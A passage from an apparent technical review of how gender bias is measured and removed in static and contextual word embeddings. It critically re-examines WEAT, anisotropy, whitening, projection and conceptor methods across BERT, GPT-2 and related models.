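| Size of *engineer*'s component along g | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Direct bias of *engineer* | 0.28 | 0.028 |
| Cosine of *engineer* with *he* | 0.936 | 0.9994 |
| Cosine of *engineer* with *she* | 0.600 | 0.9960 |
| WEAT difference between the two cosines | 0.336 | 0.0033 |

Direct bias divides the gender component by the length of *engineer*, so the score falls about tenfold. The WEAT difference divides by the lengths of both words compared and falls about a hundredfold.

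If every word has the same offset, the WEAT effect size d does not change, because the offset shrinks both the gap between the two groups of target words and the words' spread by a factor of 101. The match is exact only if the words also have the same original length. A shared offset therefore cannot explain a low d in a contextual model, but an offset that varies between words can, because it can change d.

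### How crowded contextual vectors are

Vectors are anisotropic when they crowd into a narrow range of directions. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured anisotropy in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 as the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words from different sentences. Vectors spread evenly in all directions would give an average of zero. In all three models, every layer above the input layer was anisotropic. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer.

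Ethayarajh also measured self-similarity, the average cosine between a word's vectors in different sentences, and subtracted the average cosine between random words as a baseline. Self-similarity is hard to interpret without this baseline. For example, if a word has a self-similarity of 0.95 but random words have an average cosine of 0.99, two uses of that word are less alike, on average, than two unrelated words.

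The adjusted self-similarity fell in the higher layers of all three models and was lowest in GPT-2. *The*, *of* and *to* were among the words whose vectors varied most, even though they have few distinct senses, so the variety of contexts seems to matter more than the number of meanings. The bias score for *nurse* can therefore depend heavily on the sentence, especially in the last layer, which many tests use.

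The subtraction exaggerates the trend, however. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so if random words have an average cosine of 0.99, the adjusted self-similarity cannot exceed 0.01, even for a word whose vector never changes.

A third measure was the share of variance in a word's vectors that a single direction can explain. After a similar adjustment, this share averaged below 5% in every layer of every model. Ethayarajh concluded that a static embedding would be a poor replacement for contextual vectors.

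The 5% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition, which divides the largest squared singular value of a word's vectors by the sum of all their squared singular values. For vectors of equal length, this share cannot be smaller than their average cosine similarity. In layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, even random words had an average cosine similarity of about 0.6, yet the reported share before adjustment was only about 30%. The calculation probably measured variance around each word's mean vector. If so, the 5% figure means that a word's vectors vary in many directions, but it doesn't measure how well the mean vector would represent the word.

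Ethayarajh's benchmark results also suggest that one vector per word can work well. Vectors from BERT's first layer, reduced to one per word, beat GloVe on seven of nine standard word tests.

### A few coordinates dominate the cosine

The anisotropy comes mostly from a handful of coordinates. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured each coordinate's contribution by averaging its term over 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens. They then deleted the largest contributors, recomputed the cosines and calculated r², the share of variance in the original cosines that the new ones explain. The table gives their results for the final layer of four contextual models and for two static embeddings. RoBERTa is a retrained variant of BERT, and XLNet is another model from 2019.

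| Model | Mean cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | r² after deleting one | r² after deleting three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3% | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 11% | 0.987 | 0.954 |
| BERT | 0.370 | 69% | 0.213 | 0.214 |
| RoBERTa | 0.745 | 66% | 0.566 | 0.301 |
| GPT-2 | 0.885 | 76% | 0.819 | 0.232 |
| XLNet | 0.884 | 97% | 0.028 | 0.024 |

The contextual models' vectors have 768 coordinates each, but deleting just one from BERT's or XLNet's largely changes which pairs of words look similar. Timkey and van Schijndel call such coordinates rogue dimensions. One in XLNet's final layer has an average value of 180, while the others average about −0.08. The offset in the worked example is only 10.

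A coordinate can distort cosines in two ways. If it is large but nearly constant across words, it raises every cosine without affecting which pairs are most alike. If it varies a lot between words, it can determine which pairs are most alike, even when its average is zero and the space does not look anisotropic. The mean cosine reflects only the first problem, so it is a poor guide to a bias score's reliability. For example, BERT has a much lower mean cosine than GPT-2, but deleting a single coordinate changes BERT's similarities far more than GPT-2's.

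Rogue dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, two tokens in first position have an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere. Template sentences such as "Adam is there." begin with the test word, so in these layers the vector for *Adam* may reflect its position more than the name.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the models rely on these coordinates by setting each coordinate to zero in turn and measuring how much the predicted word probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated the cosine had almost no effect on the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. Cosine similarity can therefore depend mostly on coordinates that the model hardly uses.

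They also repeated Ethayarajh's measurements after deleting five coordinates. The mean cosine similarity was then at most 0.25 in every layer of every model, and different uses of the same word were clearly more alike than random words, even in the last layers. Much of the apparent loss of word identity in higher layers was therefore due to the deleted coordinates' effect on cosine similarity.

Instead of deleting coordinates, one can standardise the vectors by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This brought cosine similarities closer to human judgements of word similarity in almost every layer. Subtracting the mean alone did not help in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also have very high variance.

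### When the offset differs between words

An uneven offset can reverse a WEAT result. Suppose the worked example also includes *nurse* at (−0.28, 0.96), the mirror image of *engineer*. With an offset of 10 for every word, a word's cosine with *he* minus its cosine with *she* is 0.0033 for *engineer* and −0.0033 for *nurse*. The differences are tiny, but *engineer* still scores as more male than *nurse*.

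If the offset stays at 10 for *he* and *nurse* but drops to 2 for *she* and *engineer*, the difference becomes 0.0116 for *engineer* and 0.0644 for *nurse*, so *nurse* now looks more male than *engineer*. Nothing about gender has changed, and *nurse* is close to *he* only because both have a large third coordinate. With these two target words, d goes from 2 to −2.

The reversal requires the offset to differ both between the target words and between the attribute words. If it differed only between *he* and *she*, both targets would shift by about the same amount, and most of the shift would cancel. In a real test, both differences could arise if the word lists differed in frequency, sentence position or how often the model splits their words into pieces.

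### Averaging a word's vectors

One way to apply the older tests to a contextual model is to turn its many vectors for a word into a single one. Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020), in *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, did this in two steps:

1. If the model splits a word into pieces, combine their vectors into one vector for that occurrence of the word.
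2. Collect sentences containing the word and combine its vectors from all of them.

Of the several ways of combining vectors tested, taking the mean at both steps produced similarities that best matched human ratings. Averaging over sentences worked much better than giving the model the word on its own. With 500,000 sentences across the whole vocabulary, vectors from layer 6 of the larger BERT model had a correlation of 0.51 with human ratings on one standard test, compared with 0.44 for word2vec. With more sentences, the best results generally came from later layers, probably because vectors in those layers vary more between contexts and averaging removes that variation.

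Bommasani and colleagues then measured gender, racial and religious bias in nine pretrained models, using direct bias and other researchers' measures for static embeddings. The table compares three measures of gender bias in profession names. The second, following Garg and colleagues (2018), is the absolute difference between a profession's cosines with the average male and average female vectors. The third, adapted from Manzini and colleagues (2019), averages the profession's cosines with male and female words.

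| Model | Direct bias | Difference of cosines | Average of cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.240 |
| GloVe | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.196 |
| BERT base | 0.074 | 0.031 | 0.319 |
| RoBERTa base | 0.041 | 0.008 | 0.855 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.493 | 0.018 | 0.646 |

RoBERTa and GPT-2 are the least biased models in the table by the second measure and the most biased by the third. In BERT base, the average of cosines rose until the next-to-last layer and then fell slightly, while the difference of cosines stayed roughly constant across layers. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that bias measures are dramatically inconsistent and that, without a reliable measure, researchers cannot tell whether a debiasing method works.

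### Why the measures contradict each other

Much of the contradiction comes from the third measure. Bommasani and Liang (2022) point out in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* that this measure adds a word's cosines with male and female words when it should subtract one from the other. A word equally close to *man* and *woman* can therefore have a high bias score.

A shared offset moves the two measures in opposite directions. In the worked example, it raises the average of *engineer*'s two cosines from 0.768 to 0.998 and lowers their difference from 0.336 to 0.0033. The third measure therefore mainly measures anisotropy, which is high in RoBERTa and GPT-2. The measure's peak at BERT's next-to-last layer also matches Timkey and van Schijndel's results, in which the mean cosine of random tokens reached 0.506 at layer 11 and dropped to 0.370 at layer 12.

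A shared offset should make direct bias smaller, so it doesn't explain GPT-2's direct bias of 0.493. The original method scales the vectors to length one before finding the gender direction, but Bommasani and colleagues did not. If *he* has an offset of 10 and *she* has an offset of 12, the largest difference between them is in the third coordinate, so the gender direction points mostly along it. *Engineer* also has a large third coordinate, so its direct bias rises from 0.028 to 0.84. Scaling all the vectors to length one first would give about 0.025. Something similar may have happened in GPT-2, whose rogue dimensions vary greatly between words.

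Bommasani and colleagues also inferred that training data alone does not determine bias, since BERT base and BERT large were trained on the same text but had different patterns of bias across their layers. That may be true, but anisotropy also differs between layers and models, so the scores do not show whether the associations themselves differ.

### What averaging can hide

Bommasani and Liang object that averaging may distort the associations in the original vectors. They call a single bias value for a contextual model a "type error", because the bias depends on the text. BERT's vectors for articles in the *New York Times* will differ in gender bias from its vectors for posts in a misogynistic forum.

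The average also mixes the model's associations with those of the sampled sentences. If *she* appears near *nurse* in most of them, the averaged vector for *nurse* will include much of the effect that *she* has on nearby words. Sampling sentences with more male nurses would change the vector even if the model stayed the same.

As an alternative, Bommasani and Liang train a linear classifier on the vectors from individual sentences. People label a sample of sentences by whether the profession is associated with men, women or neither. The classifier learns to predict these labels from BERT's vector for the profession and then labels more sentences. The score is the female share of the gendered labels minus one half, so it runs from −0.5 (always male) to 0.5 (always female). The averaging method puts cosines on the same scale. The table compares the results for text from Wikipedia.

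| Profession | People reading the text | Averaged BERT vectors | Classifier on BERT vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | −0.500 | −0.020 | −0.384 |
| Soldier | −0.473 | −0.025 | −0.389 |
| Librarian | −0.105 | −0.003 | −0.333 |
| Dancer | 0.167 | 0.035 | 0.090 |
| Nurse | 0.373 | 0.066 | 0.111 |

The two BERT methods agree on the direction of the bias for these five professions and for the other three that Bommasani and Liang tested. The averaged scores are much smaller. The method divides the female cosine by the sum of the female and male cosines, so a large shared component brings the ratio close to one half for every word. The smaller scores therefore do not show that averaging distorts the associations.

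The ranking of professions is more informative. *Businessman* had the most male score with averaged vectors, but the classifier placed it closer to neutral than *carpenter* or *librarian*. This is weak evidence of distortion because the comparison covers only eight professions. The classifier is also an imperfect standard, since it scored *librarian* as far more male than human readers did.

### Whitening the space before the test

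If the shape of the space distorts bias scores, one can correct the shape and repeat the tests. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, did this with whitening, which replaces each vector x with

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean vector of a large reference sample, and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Subtracting μ removes any offset that all the vectors share. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) shrinks directions with high variance and stretches those with low variance, so that the variance is equal in every direction. Standardising rescales each coordinate separately, so it leaves any correlations between coordinates in place. Ono and colleagues used ZCA whitening, which moves the vectors least of the several transformations that equalise variance in this way.

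The ten tests of Caliskan and colleagues were run on seven models: two static (word2vec and GloVe), three contextual (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2), and SimCSE versions of BERT and RoBERTa, whose additional training spreads sentence vectors more evenly. In the contextual models, each test word's vector was the average of its final-layer vectors from up to 20 Wikipedia sentences. The mean μ and covariance Σ were estimated from up to 100,000 samples per model.

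After whitening, 12 of the 70 results were no longer significant at the 0.05 level, and 10 others had become significant. The last column of the table shows the mean absolute change in d over the ten tests, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Mean cosine before | Results that lost significance | Results that gained it | Average change in d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.059 | 3 | 0 | 0.45 |
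| GloVe | 0.192 | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | 1 | 3 | 0.29 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 | 2 | 1 | 0.62 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 3 | 2 | 0.51 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0 | 1 | 0.42 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 2 | 3 | 1.05 |

After whitening, the mean cosine was at most 0.04 in every model. Before whitening, BERT's mean cosine was 0.821, more than twice the 0.370 that Timkey and van Schijndel found in its final layer, so estimates of anisotropy depend on how researchers sample the vectors.

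### Did whitening correct the scores?

The case for whitening is strongest in GPT-2. Before whitening, GPT-2 associated weapons with pleasantness more strongly than it did musical instruments (d = −0.87), which is implausible. Whitening changed the score to 1.05, in the expected direction. The score for flowers and insects rose from 0.25 to 1.13. The correlation between GPT-2's cosines and human judgements of word similarity also rose, from 0.263 to 0.620 on one test. GPT-2's vectors evidently contain associations that the raw cosines did not show.

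The results for gender are less clear. Correcting the geometry changed GPT-2's score for mathematics, the arts and gender from −0.58 to 0.69, and its score for science and the arts from −0.54 to 0.81. Ono and colleagues take these reversals as a sign that severe anisotropy can invert an association, but none of the four scores was significant, so the reversals could be due to chance. The career/family score rose only from 0.30 to 0.59 and was not significant before or after the correction. The correction did not reveal a clear career/family association in GPT-2, where SEAT and CEAT had also shown little.

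Counting only changes in significance misses many shifts. Ono and colleagues classify GPT-2's reversed gender scores as stable because they never crossed the 0.05 threshold. Of the 70 results, 22 crossed it. Another 13 moved by more than 0.5 without crossing it, including seven that remained significant and six that were never significant. In total, half of the results changed noticeably.

This also makes RoBERTa look more stable than it was. Only one of its results changed significance, despite its mean cosine of 0.954, but four of its scores moved by more than 0.5. Its average change in d was 0.42, slightly less than word2vec's. Apart from GPT-2, the models show no clear link between anisotropy and the size of the changes. The offset example suggests this is because the mean cosine mostly reflects what all the vectors share, and d is insensitive to that.

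Word2vec's vectors had little anisotropy to correct, but whitening still reduced their mathematics/arts bias score from 0.97 to 0.09 and their science/arts score from 1.14 to 0.59. Neither score was significant afterwards. Whitening slightly improved the vectors' agreement with human similarity judgements on one word test and slightly worsened it on another, so these results don't indicate that the lower bias scores are more accurate.

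Whitening may remove part of a real association, because it shrinks every direction with high variance, whether the variance comes from a rogue dimension or from a difference in meaning. If gender is one of the main ways word2vec's vectors differ, whitening will reduce its effect on the bias score. A score that disappears after whitening may therefore have reflected either an artefact or a real association that whitening weakened.

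The same uncertainty applies to the race tests, which account for eight of the 12 lost results. These tests also overlap in the names they use, so the eight losses are not independent. In both static models, two of the race tests have the same effect sizes as each other, both before and after whitening, although their attribute lists should differ. This suggests that the same list may have been used for both tests.

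Ono and colleagues acknowledge that another reference corpus might give different results and that they did not vary the small constant that keeps the calculation stable. They tested only the final layer, where anisotropy is often strong, so the results may not apply to middle layers. They also may not apply to current large language models, because the contextual models tested have only 12 layers each and date from 2021 or earlier. Ono and colleagues recommend reporting scores from before and after whitening side by side.

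### Projecting onto a learned axis

Another option is to replace the cosine. Omrani Sabbaghi and colleagues did so in 2023 with a method that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations*, applied to four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. They trained a linear support vector machine to separate 25 pleasant words from 25 unpleasant ones. The direction it learned, v, serves as an axis of pleasantness, and a vector E has the score

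u(E) = E · v

Like RIPA, this score does not divide by the length of the word's vector. An offset shared by all words adds the same amount to every score, so it cancels in comparisons between two groups. In the worked example, projecting *engineer* onto g gives −0.28 with or without the third coordinate.

Zhang and colleagues checked the axis against people's ratings of how pleasant words are. For words that the model splits into pieces, using the last piece gave correlations between 0.75 and 0.87, while using the first gave 0.37 to 0.71. The axis therefore measures pleasantness fairly well in these models if one uses the last piece. Most cosine tests have not been checked this directly, although this check validates the scores of individual words rather than differences between social groups.

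To measure bias, they wrote descriptions of a person that combined twelve attributes, such as race, age and social class, then replaced one attribute with its opposite and recorded how the score of the word *person* changed. One of their measures divides the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, as d does. Another is the variance of the scores across all descriptions, which grows with vector length. Comparisons of that variance between models or layers would again depend on geometry, because a layer with longer vectors would appear more biased even if the relative differences between groups were the same.

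## Does projecting out a bias direction work on contextual models?

In word2vec, researchers can project a gender direction out of only the table of word vectors, but in BERT they can project it out of the fixed subword vectors at the input, the vectors between any two of the twelve layers, or the final sentence vector.

If the gender direction is projected out of the input, later layers can rebuild the gender component from other information. Projecting it out of the finished sentence vector avoids this, but the model has already used gender to compute the rest of the vector.

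### How later layers restore a gender component

Each layer of BERT adds an update to the vector it receives. Leaving aside a rescaling step, a word's vector h becomes

h_next = h + F(h, vectors of the other words)

Projection sets h's component along the gender direction g to zero, but F can still add a new component along g. This happens if the remaining parts of the vectors contain gender information and the model learned during training to convert it into a component along g.

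As an invented example, suppose a vector's first coordinate is its position along g, with positive values for female, and its second reflects how strongly the word relates to care work. *Nurse* starts at (0.3, 0.4), and the next layer adds half of the second coordinate to the first, which gives (0.5, 0.4). If g is projected out first, *nurse* starts at (0, 0.4), and the same layer moves it to (0.2, 0.4). The word leans female again, with a first coordinate 40% as large as it would be without the projection.

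Other words in the sentence can also restore the component. In "the nurse said she was tired", BERT's attention mechanism, which combines vectors from different positions, can copy gender information from *she* to *nurse*. Editing only the vector for *nurse* does not prevent this. These two effects may explain why gender differences kept returning in Bhardwaj and colleagues' layer-by-layer experiment.

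### Editing the input vectors

Dev, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*, removed the direction between *he* and *she* from the input vectors of ELMo and BERT, and from GloVe for comparison. They removed it from every word's vector, including those of gendered words. *He* and *she* differ only along this direction, so the edit gives them identical vectors and the rest of the model processes them identically. *Man* and *woman* remain distinct because they also differ along other directions.

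The researchers measured bias with natural language inference, a task in which a model classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. "The driver owns a cabinet" neither implies nor contradicts "The man owns a cabinet" or "The woman owns a cabinet", so the correct answer for both is neutral. A model using GloVe instead predicted implication for the sentence about the man, with a probability of 0.497, and contradiction for the one about the woman, with a probability of 0.654.

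Dev and colleagues generated over two million such pairs from 164 occupations, three pairs of gendered words, and lists of verbs and objects. They trained their models on SNLI, a standard collection of labelled sentence pairs. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that the models labelled "neutral"; an unbiased model would score 100%.

| Direction removed from input vectors | GloVe | ELMo | BERT |
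|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 39.1% | 39.7% |
| *He*–*she* direction | 51.9% | 50.2% | 52.6% |
| Random direction | 40.5% | 40.2% | 29.6% |

Projection at the input helped ELMo and BERT about as much as it helped GloVe, though nearly half the answers were still wrong. BERT's accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs stayed at 90.2% after projection, and ELMo's fell only slightly, from 88.4% to 88.0%.

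The result for BERT is less certain than the other two. Removing a random direction lowered its score by ten percentage points, although Dev and colleagues call the effect negligible. Removing one random direction out of 768 should make little difference, so the score may vary considerably between training runs. If so, some of the 13-point gain from removing the gender direction could also be due to chance.

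The gain in BERT also depended on the timing of the edit. BERT is usually fine-tuned, or trained further on examples of a particular task. Removing the direction only after fine-tuning lowered the share of neutral answers slightly, to 37.1%. The improvement appeared only when the edit was also in place during fine-tuning, so that the model learned the task without that direction.

Dev and colleagues also tried removing a gender direction from each of ELMo's three layers. To find the directions, they averaged each word's vectors over a million sentences. Every layer had a clear gender direction, but removing these directions raised the share of neutral answers only to 41.9%, compared with 41.2% when random directions were removed.

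Editing all the layers probably did worse than editing the input alone because the researchers subtracted the directions only after ELMo had computed all its vectors. By then, the upper layers had processed the unedited input and could have spread its gender information across many directions. When the researchers edited the input first, the upper layers received less gender information.

The training data for the inference task can matter more than the projection. In *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, Kaneko and Bollegala (2021) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, whose sentence pairs come from many genres, and ran a similar test. The unedited model answered "neutral" for 96.4% of the test pairs, and Dev's projection raised the figure to 97.3%. Much of the bias in the original experiment may therefore have come from SNLI, which Dev and colleagues acknowledge contains stereotypes.

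### Editing the finished sentence vector

*Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2020) adapted hard debiasing to whole sentences. Its method, SentenceDebias, finds a bias subspace from real sentences and gender-swapped copies, as the studies of ELMo did, but uses one vector per sentence. The sentences come from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, the television series *Friends* and spoken video reviews. SentenceDebias then takes the vector of any new sentence and subtracts the component that lies in this subspace.

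The method assumes that gender occupies the same subspace in every sentence, whatever its topic. It omits the equalising step of hard debiasing because nobody could list every pair of sentences to equalise.

The paper is unclear about how it centres the vectors before the principal component analysis. Its main formula subtracts the mean of all the male sentences from each male sentence, and the mean of all the female sentences from each female one. This would remove the difference the method is meant to find. The summary of the algorithm has a different subscript, which may refer to the mean of each sentence pair, as in the original method.

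On the SEAT test of male and female names with career and family words, SentenceDebias changed BERT's effect size from 0.477 to −0.096. After Liang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the effect size was only 0.036, and SentenceDebias changed it to −0.109, a slightly larger association in the opposite direction.

The drop from 0.477 partly follows from the method, because SentenceDebias removes a subspace meant to contain the difference between male and female sentences, and SEAT measures whether sentences with male names have different associations from sentences with female names. A better test is whether the edit changes the model's predictions.

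### Lower bias or a worse language model?

In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques for Pre-trained Language Models*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) applied SentenceDebias to BERT, its variants ALBERT and RoBERTa, and GPT-2. They evaluated it with SEAT and two tests based on word predictions.

StereoSet gives a model a sentence with a blank and three possible words: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it and one that makes no sense. The stereotype score is how often the model prefers the stereotyped word to the anti-stereotyped one, so 50% indicates no overall preference. The language modelling score is how often it prefers a meaningful word to the nonsensical one. CrowS-Pairs, the other test, compares a sentence that expresses a stereotype with one that differs in only a few words.

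The table shows how the scores changed when Meade and colleagues removed the gender subspace. The SEAT column gives the average absolute effect size over six gender tests.

| Model | SEAT | StereoSet stereotype score | StereoSet language modelling score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.620 → 0.434 | 60.28% → 59.37% | 84.17% → 84.20% |
| ALBERT | 0.623 → 0.352 | 59.93% → 58.38% | 89.77% → 88.98% |
| RoBERTa | 0.940 → 0.846 | 66.32% → 62.77% | 88.93% → 88.94% |
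| GPT-2 | 0.113 → 0.251 | 62.65% → 56.05% | 91.01% → 87.43% |

The edit improved ALBERT most on SEAT but GPT-2 most on StereoSet, even though GPT-2's SEAT score got worse. None of GPT-2's six SEAT scores was significant before the edit, so there was little bias on that test to remove. On CrowS-Pairs, BERT improved from 57.25% to 52.29%, while GPT-2 moved only from 56.87% to 56.11%.

GPT-2 improved on StereoSet but became much worse at predicting text. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 30.2 to 65.5. A perplexity of 30 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words. Most of the Wikipedia text has little to do with gender, so the removed subspace must have held a lot of other information that GPT-2 needed. BERT's equivalent score barely changed, from 4.47 to 4.48.

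Meade and colleagues point out that a model choosing at random would get a perfect stereotype score of 50%, so a debiased model may look fairer only because it predicts words less well. A rough calculation suggests that random choices explain only part of GPT-2's improvement. If the edited model guessed at random on 8.7% of items and otherwise behaved as before, its language modelling score would drop from 91.01% to the observed 87.43%, but its stereotype score would fall only to about 61.5%, and the actual score was 56.05%. The rest of the fall could be a real reduction in bias or more specific damage, such as poor predictions of gendered words.

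The edit had little effect on GLUE, a set of language understanding tasks that require fine-tuning. BERT's average score went from 77.74 to 77.81 and GPT-2's from 73.01 to 72.63. Meade and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning helps a model relearn useful information that the edit removed. The model could also relearn gender associations this way, but their bias tests cannot show whether it does because they ran them before fine-tuning.

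The method they found most reliable, Self-Debias, does not use projection. It prompts the model to produce discriminatory text, then lowers the probability of the words this prompt makes more likely. It improved the gender stereotype scores of BERT and GPT-2 on both StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs while raising GPT-2's perplexity only to 31.9. Because it leaves the model's vectors unchanged, it cannot debias them for use in other tasks.

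### Training every layer to ignore gendered words

Kaneko and Bollegala argue that projection cannot be transferred directly from static to contextual models. In word2vec, a word's bias lies in one vector, but in BERT it depends on millions of connected parameters and on the rest of the sentence. Their alternative is to change the parameters themselves through additional training. The training minimises

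L = 0.2 Σ (v(a) · E(t, x))² + 0.8 Σ |E(w, x) − E₀(w, x)|²

In the first sum, E(t, x) is the vector of a stereotyped word t, such as an occupation, in sentence x, and v(a) is the average vector of a gendered word a at the same layer. Making their dot product small pushes the stereotyped word's vector towards a right angle with each gendered word's vector. The second sum covers sentences that contain gendered words, and penalizes differences between each word's vector and its original version E₀(w, x).

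The first sum doesn't measure gender bias as such, because it doesn't compare male words with female ones. In the earlier two-dimensional example, *engineer* had dot products of 0.936 with *he* and 0.600 with *she*, so its loss was 0.936² + 0.600² = 1.24. After neutralising, both dot products were 0.8 and the loss was 1.28. So an unbiased vector can have a higher loss than a biased one of the same length. Hard debiasing avoids this by centring each male-female word pair.

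The table shows results for this training when applied to individual words at all layers. The SEAT columns give the average size of d over three gender tests, calculated from the published scores. As a control, Kaneko and Bollegala chose the stereotyped and gendered words at random from the combined lists. The last column is the average over five GLUE tasks. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT, and ELECTRA is a related model trained to detect replaced words.

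| Model | SEAT before | SEAT after | SEAT with random words | GLUE before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 75.8 → 74.9 |
| RoBERTa | 1.19 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 80.6 → 68.7 |
| ALBERT | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 79.2 → 67.5 |
| DistilBERT | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 70.9 → 71.5 |
| ELECTRA | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 72.0 → 73.6 |

The method greatly reduced the SEAT scores only in RoBERTa and ALBERT, which also lost about 12 points on GLUE. In BERT, the random words worked nearly as well as the chosen ones. The researchers used one of the three SEAT tests to choose their training settings, so the averages probably overstate the improvement.

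The missing centring may explain some of the damage. RoBERTa's vectors share a large component, so every stereotyped word has a large dot product with every gendered word. The training would then mostly work against this shared component, whichever words the researchers chose. Consistent with this, RoBERTa's GLUE average also dropped to 66.5 when they used random words.

Kaneko and Bollegala conclude that one must debias every layer, not only the first or the last. Their results support this for ALBERT, where the SEAT scores averaged over all layers were 0.39 after training every layer, 0.67 after training only the last and 0.79 after training only the first. For BERT, the averages were 0.38, 0.38 and 0.41 in the same order, so the choice of layer hardly mattered.

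### Shrinking directions instead of removing them

If a direction contains both gender and other information, as GPT-2's seems to, shrinking it might do less damage than removing it. Yifei, Ungar and Sedoc (2022), in *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models*, tested this using conceptors, matrices that shrink some directions more than others. They collected the contextual vectors of n occurrences of gendered words as the columns of a matrix X and computed

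C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹, where R = XXᵀ/n

Here I is the identity matrix, and α controls the strength of the edit, which debiases a vector by multiplying it by I − C. If the gendered words have an average squared component of λ along one of R's principal directions, the edit keeps 1/(1 + α²λ) of a vector's component in that direction. With α = 1, it keeps 20% when λ is 4 and 91% when λ is 0.1.

The matrix X contains the gendered words' own vectors, not the differences between male and female word vectors. The edit therefore shrinks every prominent component of these vectors, including any that all words share. This resembles whitening, so some of the change in SEAT scores may come from reshaping the space rather than from losing gender information.

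Applying a conceptor to BERT's final vectors lowered the average SEAT score from 0.620 to 0.311, compared with 0.434 for SentenceDebias. BERT's GLUE average rose from 77.74 to 79.51. However, the 0.311 was the best SEAT result among the many combinations of text collections and word lists that Yifei and colleagues tried. Other settings using the same text collection generally scored 0.35 to 0.40.

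They also built a version of BERT with a conceptor after every layer. Without further training, its SEAT score was 0.336, no better than when they edited only the final vectors. Further training on ordinary text lowered the score to 0.280. When they kept the newly trained parameters but removed the conceptors, the score rose to 0.592, almost as high as in the original BERT, so the parameters could still produce the bias without the conceptors to suppress it.

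The score of 0.280 also came from early in the additional training. With more training, the score fluctuated and rose again. Yifei and colleagues think this may be because the model relearned the bias.

The SEAT results do not match the model's behaviour on WinoBias, which tests whether a model can tell which person a pronoun refers to. Some sentences pair a pronoun with a stereotypical occupation, such as *her* with *nurse*, and others go against the stereotype. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers that it finds.

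| Model | Male, stereotypical | Male, anti-stereotypical | Female, stereotypical | Female, anti-stereotypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 66.4 | 58.9 | 31.8 | 17.0 |
| Conceptor on final vectors | 69.5 | 48.1 | 52.8 | 20.1 |
| Conceptors in every layer, with training | 41.0 | 39.3 | 57.6 | 56.6 |

Applying the conceptor to the final vectors halved the SEAT score but more than doubled the average gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, from 11.2 to 27.0 points. It made BERT much better at linking female pronouns to stereotypically female occupations but hardly better at linking them to stereotypically male ones. Yifei and colleagues accept this trade-off because the average gap between male and female pronouns narrowed from 38.3 to 22.3 points.

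The trained version nearly eliminated the effect of stereotypes. The paper reports a remaining gap of 4.1 points, although the F1 scores in its table imply about 1.4. This model scored about 17 points lower on male pronouns than on female ones, whereas the original BERT had scored 38 points higher on male pronouns.

### Comparing 74 edited versions of BERT

Dawkins, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2024), in *Projective Methods for Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Language Models*, compared edits at different depths more systematically. They used four levels:

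1. The finished sentence vector, just before the model makes its prediction.
2. The CLS vector from layer 12.
3. The vectors of all tokens from layer 11.
4. The vectors inside layer 11's attention mechanism, which determine where each token looks and what it copies.

Each level includes all the edits above it in the list. The researchers found a separate gender subspace at each place, using a few sentence pairs that differed only in gender. At layers 11 and 12, they removed either one or two directions. They also tried a weighted version that removes part of each component, in proportion to the share of the pairs' variance that the component explains. These choices gave 74 edited models.

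Dawkins and colleagues measured stereotypes using BERT's ability to judge whether one sentence plausibly follows another. For example, BERT judges whether "She started cooking and cleaning" plausibly follows "My mother came into the house", and does the same for "She started drinking beer and playing pool". They took the sentences from StereoSet, corrected or removed faulty examples, and added gender-swapped copies. Without these copies, a difference in BERT's judgments of the two continuations could reflect their length or wording.

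For each example, the strength of the stereotype is

s = p(stereotyped) − p(anti-stereotyped) + p′(stereotyped) − p′(anti-stereotyped)

where p is the probability that the continuation follows and p′ is the same for the gender-swapped copy. Swapping the gender also swaps which continuation counts as stereotyped. In one example, BERT gave a woman baking pies a probability of 0.9986 and a woman going back to study 0.0253. For a man, it gave 0.9930 for baking and 0.9888 for studying, so s = 0.9986 − 0.0253 + 0.9888 − 0.9930 = 0.969.

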